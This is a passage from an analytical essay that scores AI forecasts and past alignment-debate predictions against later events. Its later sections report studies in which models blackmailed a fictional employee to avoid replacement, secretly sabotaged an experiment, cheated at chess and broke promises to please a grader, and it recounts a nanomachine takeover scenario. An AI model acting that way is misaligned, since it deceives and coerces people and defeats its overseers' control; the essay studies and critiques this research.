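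The *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), run by someone unconnected to the AI 2027 scenario, follows 53 of its predictions. In April 2026 it listed 27 of them, or 51%, as confirmed, ahead or on track, and four as behind. Another 13 were "emerging" and nine were not yet testable. Leaving out those two groups raises the share confirmed, ahead or on track to 27 of 31, or 87%. The tracker also points out that several dangers arrived before the capabilities that were supposed to produce them. For example, Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown software flaws about a year before the scenario's Agent-2 was due to do something similar, while scores on ordinary benchmarks were behind the scenario's schedule.

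FutureSearch, a forecasting company, contributed forecasts of slower progress to the original project. In its *AI 2027 Update* (2026), one of its forecasters found an "unnerving number of parallels" with real events, but admitted that it is hard to score a story. For example, people sympathetic to AI safety lose influence or their jobs in the scenario in May 2027, and FutureSearch matched this with the Pentagon's decision in February 2026 to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Both events involve politics and AI safety, but the actors and actions differ, and anyone looking back for resemblances will find some in a story this detailed. FutureSearch moved its own forecast for superhuman programmers only from 2032 to 2031.

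Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts by several groups and called *AI 2027* one of the most accurate. That assessment is only partly independent, because it uses the 70–90% figure, which comes from the *AI 2027* team. But Todd also checked the scenario's revenue forecast, which had the leading company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, and found that Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

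### Two earlier scenarios

Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast for 2022 to 2026, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. An outside reader graded its predictions for 2022 to 2024 in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025). Of 35 predictions, 19 were completely correct, nine were ambiguous or partly correct, and seven were wrong. The share that was completely correct fell from seven out of nine for 2022 to seven out of 16 for 2024. One of the best predictions was that the largest training run would use about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations by 2024. Kokotajlo has acknowledged that AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared.

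This is impressive for 2021, but people probably chose to grade the essay because it already seemed to be coming true. Many others wrote about the future of AI that year, and nobody grades the forgotten essays. *AI 2027* is a fairer test because it was famous before the results came in. The 2021 essay also contains no AI takeover to grade. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that Kokotajlo had promised a sequel about 2027 and beyond, but went to work for OpenAI and had less freedom to speculate in public.

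Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, from June 2024, has a more mixed record. Dubach (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, found that by May 2026 eight of Aschenbrenner's predictions about technology and infrastructure had come true, including that electricity would limit the growth of data centres, and eight about politics and the economy had failed. Dubach thinks a single dated story works well for quantities that follow steady trends and badly for things like elections. The wrong predictions in *AI 2027* about China and public opinion fit this pattern.

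A grade can also go out of date quickly. In March 2026, *How did Leo do* called revenue Aschenbrenner's clearest miss, because he had predicted $100 billion a year by mid-2026 and the best figure at the time was $60 billion. By July, according to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion, although neither had done so alone. Aschenbrenner's forecast that open-source models would fade has held up worse, because several Chinese companies now release strong ones. This weakens his case that the United States could keep a long lead by guarding its companies' secrets.

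### The catastrophe is still ungraded

All of these marks are about what AI can do, how much money it makes, and how companies and governments have behaved so far. The takeover in *AI 2027* requires three further steps, none of which is due yet: automated research has to produce superintelligence within months, the resulting system has to have the wrong goals and hide them, and people have to fail to stop it.

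The AI's goals are especially uncertain. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland recalled that the team had given perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the kind of goal the AI develops in their scenario, which is to value things like power for their own sake. He explained that any specific goal would have been unlikely because it is so hard to predict which ones an AI will develop.

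In a discussion at Second Thoughts, a blog that reviewed the scenario, one reader said it combined two stories: AI makes ordinary progress until early 2027, then leaps from doing well on tests to doing most office work. Getting the first part right doesn't show that the second will happen. According to the review, people who expect an explosion and people who expect slow, complicated change make fairly similar predictions until AI is already extremely capable. Lifland thought there would be evidence before then, but that it would need careful interpretation.

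The early results should therefore change some beliefs much more than others. Anyone who thought in April 2025 that coding agents were about to stall has good reason to reconsider. But suppose someone who expects a takeover would have given these results a 60% chance, and someone who expects equally fast progress without one would have given them 55%. The results should then raise a 10% probability of takeover to only about 11%.

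### Forecasts without a story

Other people forecast the same period by answering separate questions. The research group Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people predicted where AI would be at the end of 2025.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, where 1 is a human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
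| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The survey respondents forecast the technology well, but like *AI 2027*, they overestimated SWE-bench scores and public concern. *AI 2027* was more accurate on revenue. The survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure for revenue, but Epoch AI estimates that a current one would have raised their forecast to at most about $19 billion, still far too low.

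The comparison can't show whether writing a scenario improved the forecasts, because the survey respondents already shared much of the scenario writers' outlook. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly. Respondents who expected such machines by 2030 forecast no more accurately than the rest.

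The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament drew on a wider range of views, but its participants badly underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the questions that now have answers. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a result alignment researchers had also made a bet about. The superforecasters, who had strong records on other subjects, had given this a 2.3% chance, and the experts had given it 8.6%. Across four AI results, including the medal, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% and the experts 24.6%.

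Participants did overestimate progress in some technology, expecting green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did. Over all 38 questions with answers, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Their accuracy was also almost uncorrelated with how likely they thought extinction was. The superforecasters' poor results on AI are therefore a reason to doubt their sense of how fast it will improve, but the tournament is little help in choosing between their 0.38% estimate of the chance of extinction by AI and the experts' 3%.

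AI researchers have made even larger errors. Todd describes a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them. Their median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of those problems in September 2026.

The scenario writers clearly did better than this, but they already expected fast progress, and progress was fast. Todd finds that the heads of AI companies also did fairly well and were only a little too optimistic, even though they mostly made predictions without scenarios. To find out whether scenarios themselves help, researchers would have to assign them to forecasters at random.

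The Good Judgment Project, a research programme led by Philip Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, came closest to doing so. In a forecasting tournament that began in 2011, the researchers randomly assigned volunteers to a short course in probability, a short course in scenarios, or no training. The probability course taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for common biases. The scenario course taught them to imagine more possible futures, arrange them in branching trees and keep the total probability at 100%. Everyone then forecast the same world events. Mellers and colleagues reported in 2014 that probability training improved accuracy more than scenario training did.

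The scenario course guarded against the inflated totals that Tetlock had seen when experts imagined Canada's future, so the result doesn't simply repeat that earlier failure. It suggests that an hour spent looking up how often similar things have happened is more useful than an hour spent imagining new possibilities. But most of the tournament's questions had answers within months, and many had plenty of past cases to count, while there are no past cases of an AI takeover. The volunteers also didn't write anything like *AI 2027*, in which two years of events had to fit together.

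### Why general arguments rarely get a score

Nobody publishes a scorecard for Grace's three-premise argument, because it contains no dates or quantities and its conclusion can't be graded until someone builds superhuman AI. This isn't a fault in itself, since the argument is conditional. An engineer who warns that a dam will fail if the water rises another five metres hasn't made a bad forecast just because the water is still low.

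The vagueness of a general worst-case argument becomes a fault when people use the argument for claims they could test now. The *AI 2027 Tracker* criticises most earlier AI forecasting as "vague enough to claim victory regardless of outcome". A model's bad behaviour and its good behaviour can't both raise the probability that it is misaligned. If bad behaviour raises it, good behaviour must lower it at least slightly, even if a clever model could behave well to hide misalignment.

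This difference makes it unfair to compare the two styles by their public records. Kokotajlo's team has had to explain a missed benchmark and a faulty graph, while people who rely on general arguments have had fewer chances to be wrong or to earn trust by being right.

The claim that today's training methods usually produce goals that nobody chose can be tested with dated forecasts well before superintelligence. Before a company releases its next model, a defender of the claim could predict how often the model will deceive its developers in a particular test, and name a result that would lower their estimate of the danger. Critics could do the same, and both sides' forecasts could be graded within months.

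## What past alignment debates predicted and what later models did

General arguments about AI risk rarely specify dates, but in almost twenty years of debate people have made claims that later events could support or contradict. These claims cover whether AI would take off suddenly, whether machines would understand human values, whether they would cheat and protect themselves, and how they might attack.

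### Hanson and Yudkowsky on a sudden takeoff

In late 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated on a blog what would happen once machines could improve themselves. Their posts make up much of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

Yudkowsky expected one AI to improve itself and get far ahead of everything else within "weeks or hours". He argued partly from evolution, claiming that the difference between chimpanzees and humans came mostly from better design, not bigger brains. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected something more like the Industrial Revolution, with many people building on each other's inventions. He distrusted new theories that had only explained the past, and relied on economic ideas that had already made successful predictions.

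Yudkowsky and Hanson both argued in general terms, and neither gave a date. But they also disagreed about smaller questions that now have answers. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reviews those questions to judge whose followers would have been more surprised by the next 15 years.

| Question | Yudkowsky in the debate | Hanson in the debate | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts, a good route to AI? | No | Yes, it's promising | Systems that learn from ordinary text far surpassed it |
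| Which comes first, AI or a computer copy of a human brain? | AI | The copy, by a small margin | AI is far ahead |
| Can AI systems easily share what they learn? | No, their designs differ too much | Yes, once designs become more alike | Most use similar neural networks, and developers reuse parts of one in another |
| Do improvements in one AI project help others? | Not much | Yes | Yes |
| What drives progress? | Mostly better algorithms | Mostly computing power and accumulated knowledge | Better algorithms helped, but progress depended on enormous growth in computing power |

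The review concludes that Hanson did a little better, though someone who cares a lot about Cyc could call it a draw. Hanson expected AI that could use Cyc to arrive well before AI that could read ordinary writing, which is close to the reverse of what happened.

Yudkowsky's largest error was about computing power. He guessed that a 1996 desktop computer might run a mind about as intelligent as a human. From 2012 to 2020, the computing power used to train leading systems doubled about every six months, and improvements in those systems usually depended on that growth. This weakens the case for a takeoff within hours. An AI that needs a data centre can't grow much without getting more hardware, which takes time and might attract attention. But it could still make its software more efficient, so the error doesn't rule out a sudden takeoff.

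Hanson's supporters can point out that AI has improved over many years, with several companies close together. Yudkowsky's supporters can answer that he expected sudden progress only once AI could do most of the work of improving AI, which it still couldn't do in 2026.

Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about what AlphaGo Zero showed. In 2017 the program became superhuman at the board game Go without studying any human games. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that a good design could do without centuries of human knowledge. Hanson replied that his view had always allowed narrow tools to improve quickly. The most general AI systems that came later were language models trained on a large share of everything people have written, which fits Hanson's view better.

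### The olympiad wager

In 2021 Yudkowsky had a similar argument with Paul Christiano, who also expected AI to transform the world but thought progress would be more continuous. They had trouble finding anything to bet on. Christiano offered a 25% chance that the economy would grow by more than 10% a year for four consecutive years before 2045. But Yudkowsky might not win this bet until the end of the world was close.

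Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on a bet about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records their odds. Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would be able to win a gold medal in any year from 2022 to 2025, under the same time limits as the students. Yudkowsky gave more than 16%.

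Christiano proposed keeping score in bits, where one bit means that the result was twice as likely on one person's view as on the other's. Taking the odds as exactly 8% and 16%, a gold medal would earn Yudkowsky

$$\log_2\frac{0.16}{0.08} = 1 \text{ bit}$$

and four years without one would earn Christiano

$$\log_2\frac{0.92}{0.84} \approx 0.13 \text{ bits}$$

In principle, someone who had trusted the two equally should therefore give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano after a gold medal. One reader thought this was far too much, since neither man had studied the question closely. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much.

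Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) reports that in July 2025 experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (2025) reports that OpenAI's model had two exam sessions of four and a half hours each, without tools or the internet. Readers of Christiano's post disagreed about whether this met every condition of the bet, but Yudkowsky's estimate was clearly better.

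Christiano had also given less than a 4% chance that an AI would solve the contest's hardest problem by 2025. That part of his forecast held up because both models missed a problem that was much harder than anything AI had solved before. But in July 2026, AFP reported that systems from two Chinese companies had achieved perfect scores at that year's olympiad.

The gold medal may have depended on luck, since Epoch AI found that the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already do. In 2022, Christiano had worried that a year with unusually easy problems could decide the bet, and there would be four chances for such a year to come up.

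It is also unclear how much evidence the result provides about a *sudden* takeoff. A Google system had already reached silver-medal standard in 2024, so the gold followed visible progress. Both men had thought a gold unlikely, and a forecaster who gave it a 50% chance would have scored about 1.6 bits better than Yudkowsky. The result therefore suggests that AI was improving faster than either expected, which is different from improving in one jump. Christiano had said in advance that a gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, which would change when he expected it to arrive.

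### Understanding human values and caring about them

Early writing about AI risk often used stories about instructions being followed too literally. In one of Yudkowsky's essays, a genie asked to get someone's mother out of a burning building does so in a way that kills her. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares used the scene from Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go.

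In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argued that Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleagues should think alignment is easier than they used to. He agreed that they had never expected a superintelligent machine to be unable to understand human values, and that they had always seen getting it to care about them as a further problem. But he said they had also expected it to be hard to produce a usable function that judged outcomes roughly as people do. GPT-4, a language model released that year, could already tell people which outcomes were good about as well as an ordinary person could.

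Yudkowsky replied that since 1996 he had never thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. He said the hard part was shaping what it wanted. On this view, the complexity of human values still matters because developers have to get all of it into the system's preferences, not just its knowledge.

One reader summarized the dispute in a way that Barnett accepted as fair to his side. If describing human values from scratch took a million bits, a programmer with a good language model could replace most of that description with a short instruction to ask the model what is good, making the target far easier to specify. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, answered that an instruction to phone a random person and ask them is also short, but wouldn't make a superintelligence safe. Others thought the comparison was unfair because a language model can work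 inside a larger system with access to all the same information, while a person on the phone would be too slow and would lack the context.

Barnett seems right that the stories of the genie and the broom are poor guides to how current systems fail. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues admitted that they hadn't expected AI to become so good with language so early. That mistake about the order of events is significant, because early language ability gives researchers years to work with systems that understand people but can't yet overpower them. Yudkowsky was more pessimistic, and thought the success of deep learning made alignment less likely to succeed overall because deep learning systems are so hard to understand.

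His reply to Barnett is still reasonable, since a system's good answers about ethics don't show what it would do with power. But another commenter asked how anyone could tell whether a model had preferences or was only predicting human ones. If no observation could count as evidence that a model cares what people want, then no language model's behavior could count against the theory. Researchers need cases where a model knows what people want and has a reason to do something else.

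### Blackmail in a simulated office

Past alignment debates produced two general predictions. One is that a system trained to get a high score will exploit any gap between the score and what its developers wanted. The other, which follows from instrumental convergence, is that capable agents will try to avoid being shut down.

In 2025 Anthropic tested models in simulated offices. In the best-known scenario, an AI handling a fictional company's email learns that it will soon be replaced and that the employee responsible is having an affair. Models from several companies threatened to reveal the affair unless the employee called off the replacement. In one version of the scenario, Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs.

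Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute thought people were reading too much into results like this. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compared these results to research from the 1960s and 1970s in which apes seemed to learn sign language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. But when the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded and counted the signs of another chimpanzee, Nim, he found that Nim's trainers had been unknowingly prompting them.

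Summerfield and colleagues made four complaints about research on AI scheming:

- **Anecdotes.** People often repeat the story of GPT-4 hiring a worker to solve a test meant to keep out bots, and lying to them. They seldom add that a researcher suggested using the hiring site and did the browsing.
- **Missing controls.** In one study, researchers told models to underperform on a test, and the models did. This may show only that models follow instructions.
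- **Weak theory.** A model told both to finish a task and to shut down has conflicting instructions. If it wavered in the same way between recommending two desserts, nobody would call it a threat to humanity.
- **Exaggerated language.** Researchers write that models "pretend" or "understand that they are scheming", when simpler explanations remain.

Summerfield and colleagues also criticized how the blackmail scenario was staged. It put the model under strong pressure and closed off other ways of reaching its goal, so the results are weak evidence of how often a model would blackmail anyone in a real office. They compare a model to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly without being one. They don't claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future systems.

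The criticism of the 96% figure is fair, because nobody should treat it as a forecast. The actor comparison is less reassuring, because a human actor knows when they are performing, but an AI agent might play the same part with access to a real company's email. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether the situation was a test, it blackmailed in about 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in about 7% where it wrote that it was a test. A model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour, but these figures don't suggest that it was only playing along with a test.

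The critics had a stronger case when they asked for simpler explanations, and Anthropic later found one. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that the company's safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats and hadn't covered agents that use tools. The model treated an unfamiliar situation as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved like an AI in science fiction. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

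They tested several ways of retraining models:

| Training | Rate of misbehaviour before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in similar scenarios | 22% | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | 22% | about 3% |
| A much smaller set of chats in which the AI advises a *user* facing an ethical dilemma | 22% | about 1% |
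| Documents about Anthropic's principles, plus stories about admirable AI | 65% | 19% |

The first three rows show an average over three kinds of misbehaviour, and the last row shows blackmail alone.

If the models had blackmailed people because survival is useful for almost any goal, stories about admirable AI should have had little effect. The large drop in blackmail suggests that these models were mostly imitating a kind of character. This counts against treating the blackmail as direct confirmation of instrumental convergence, though a more capable system that plans further ahead might resort to blackmail through reasoning.

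heise's *Anthropic finds answer* reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had passed the blackmail test. Passing is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on similar scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than later models. The advice chats are more encouraging because they looked nothing like the test and also improved behaviour elsewhere.

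New scenarios have continued to produce failures. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) placed 12 models in a fictional AI laboratory where the model had objected to an experiment and lost the argument. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. One other model acted covertly once, and the remaining ten never did in 200 runs, although many interfered openly. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce failures, so they warn against using these rates to rank models. Gemini also wrote in 12 of 20 runs that it might be in a test. It was opposing an experiment it thought was wrong, so its sabotage is evidence that models will deceive people, but not that they seek to preserve themselves.

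### Pleasing the grader

The evidence is stronger for the prediction about flawed objectives. Summerfield and colleagues accept that OpenAI's o3 often cheated at chess, since it tried to rewrite the board position in 74% of its games against a powerful chess program. They are more doubtful about other models in the same study, because the researchers also counted some unexpected moves as cheating when these may just have been bad moves.

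A model that cheats might have learned a few tricks, or it might be aiming at whatever earns a reward. When the grader (the program that scores the model's answers) rewards helpfulness, a model aiming at reward will act like one aiming to help its users, so the two are hard to tell apart.

Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to separate them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did the following:

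1. Write thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos, in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leaders insist on honesty.
2. Write a second set in which the preferences are the other way round.
3. Train one copy of a model on each set, so that the copies have opposite beliefs.
4. Give both copies a programming task in which they must promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but need it to finish.
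5. Compare how often they break the promise.

A model that cared only about its developers' wishes would break the promise more often when it believed OpenAI's leaders wanted the task finished, while a model that cared about the grader would break it less often in that case.

Højmark and colleagues tested versions of o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training. The early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The gap between the two conditions therefore grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

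This study avoids several of the faults that Summerfield and colleagues had described a year earlier. Each copy serves as a control for the other. The researchers also tested harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code, and conflicts between other authorities. Across 14 programming tests, the grader's influence grew during training, while the relative influence of users, OpenAI's leaders and European law changed comparatively little. In a separate experiment, they tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. The grader's preference shifted that model's choice of coding style by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

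The study also has limits. The promise task is a staged conflict that closely resembles the situations in the invented documents, though a second test about falsifying reports gave a similar result. On two of the four main programming tests, the increase was small or uncertain. The late version had also broken its promise at a rate close to 87% before reading any of the documents, so the large gap came mostly from a drop when it believed the grader wanted honesty. When the researchers checked their method on a model trained to please *users*, it gave the wrong answer on three of four tests, which they attribute to that model rather than the method. Since the o3 versions had no safety training, the results don't show how often a released model would behave this way.

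The study also bears on Barnett's dispute with Yudkowsky. In one transcript, the late version recalls that OpenAI's leaders treat any broken promise as a failure, works out that the grader will only check whether the code runs, and breaks its promise. It knew what its developers wanted and did something else, so a model can understand what people want without caring about it, as Yudkowsky said. But the model pursued what its training had rewarded, which is much more predictable than the strange goals usually assumed in his argument. Developers can check whether a model is trying to please its grader, and they can try to improve the grader.

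### The nanomachines

Nintil quotes a 2022 account of how Yudkowsky thought a superintelligent AI might kill everyone. In that account, the AI tricks people into making the first parts of a microscopic factory. The factory builds self-copying machines out of diamond-like material, and these machines spread through the air, hide in people's bodies and strike on a timer.

Chemists had argued about such machines long before Yudkowsky described his scenario. Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry, objected in 2001 that a machine that placed atoms one by one would need fingers made of atoms, which would be too thick to fit into the space around each atom and too sticky to release it. The engineer Eric Drexler, who had popularised the idea, replied that living cells already contain molecular machines. Smalley answered that those machines need water and can make only a limited range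 of materials. Nobody has yet built anything like the machines in Yudkowsky's scenario.

Bacteria copy themselves, so Smalley's objection applies only to the special materials and abilities that make Yudkowsky's version of microscopic killers so hard to stop.

Defenders usually say that the nanomachines were only an illustration, and that a superintelligence would find something better. They argue that someone in the tenth century guessing how people would one day cool a room wouldn't have thought of air conditioning. Nintil replies that we now know the laws of physics fairly well, so probably fewer such surprises remain.

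Yudkowsky also relied on nanotechnology for more than "illustration". He called the scenario his "lower-bound model", meaning the least a superintelligence could do, and said detailed analysis supported it. In 2008 he had said a takeoff would probably include "full-scale molecular nanotechnology". If chemists are right that such machines are impossible, his estimate of what a superintelligence could do quickly was too high.

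The general danger doesn't depend on specific mechanisms such as nanotechnology. A reader on the forum LessWrong complained in 2013 that nanotechnology was an unnecessary detail that made the argument sound like science fiction. Nintil removed nanotechnology, runaway self-improvement and superhuman persuasion, and still found dangerous scenarios in which an AI had only speed, a perfect memory and better planning. But Nintil assumed that the AI was hostile and that safety research had failed.

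Without nanomachines to manufacture what it needs, an AI would depend on power stations, computer chips and human helpers for longer, so people would have more time to notice an attack and more places to intervene. A writer who responds to a chemist's correction by calling the story an illustration can't also cite it as evidence on the grounds that readers find it convincing.

### Right, or loose enough to fit?

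The general claims have matched the behavior of later models better than the detailed stories have. The claims may have been right, or they may have ruled out so little that almost any behavior would have fitted them. A prediction is weak evidence if it would probably have seemed to succeed whether or not the claim behind it was right. A coherent story is also weak evidence when such stories are easy to write.

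The prediction about flawed objectives would have been wrong if AI systems had become much more capable without ever gaming their tests. But it included no estimate of how often they would cheat or how much harm would follow, and many people who don't expect a catastrophe would have predicted cheating too. Its success is good evidence that training can produce unwanted aims, but much weaker evidence that those aims will lead to a takeover.

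The claim about self-preservation has less support, because imitation explains the blackmail at least as well. The claim about caring was even looser in 2023. If GPT-4 had been bad at ethics, people could have said human values were too complex for it, and when it was good at ethics, they could say it didn't care. Højmark and colleagues' method makes a version of that claim testable, since the late version of o3 could have followed its developers' wishes and didn't. The original claim of a takeoff within weeks or hours hasn't been tested yet.

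Hindsight makes these predictions harder to judge. Years after debating Hanson, Yudkowsky recalled having argued that humans can design cars without a part of the brain devoted to car design. He said that simple, general systems like GPT-3 had proved him more right than he had expected. The reviewer who compared the two men's predictions searched the text of the debate for this argument and couldn't find it. One reader of the review distinguished forecasters, who predict the future, from astrologers, who write things that people will later interpret as correct predictions. A prediction may be of the second kind if people still disagree about what it meant after the events.

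Critics also select their evidence. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* deliberately focuses on Yudkowsky's mistakes because its author thought newcomers had heard only about his successes. The reviewer of the 2008 debate tried to avoid such selection by judging everything in a single collection, but still had to decide which remarks counted as predictions and how much each one mattered.

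The olympiad bet is easier to judge because both men published their odds more than three years before the result. But they bet on only one question, which they chose after failing to agree on others, and the result provided one bit of evidence.
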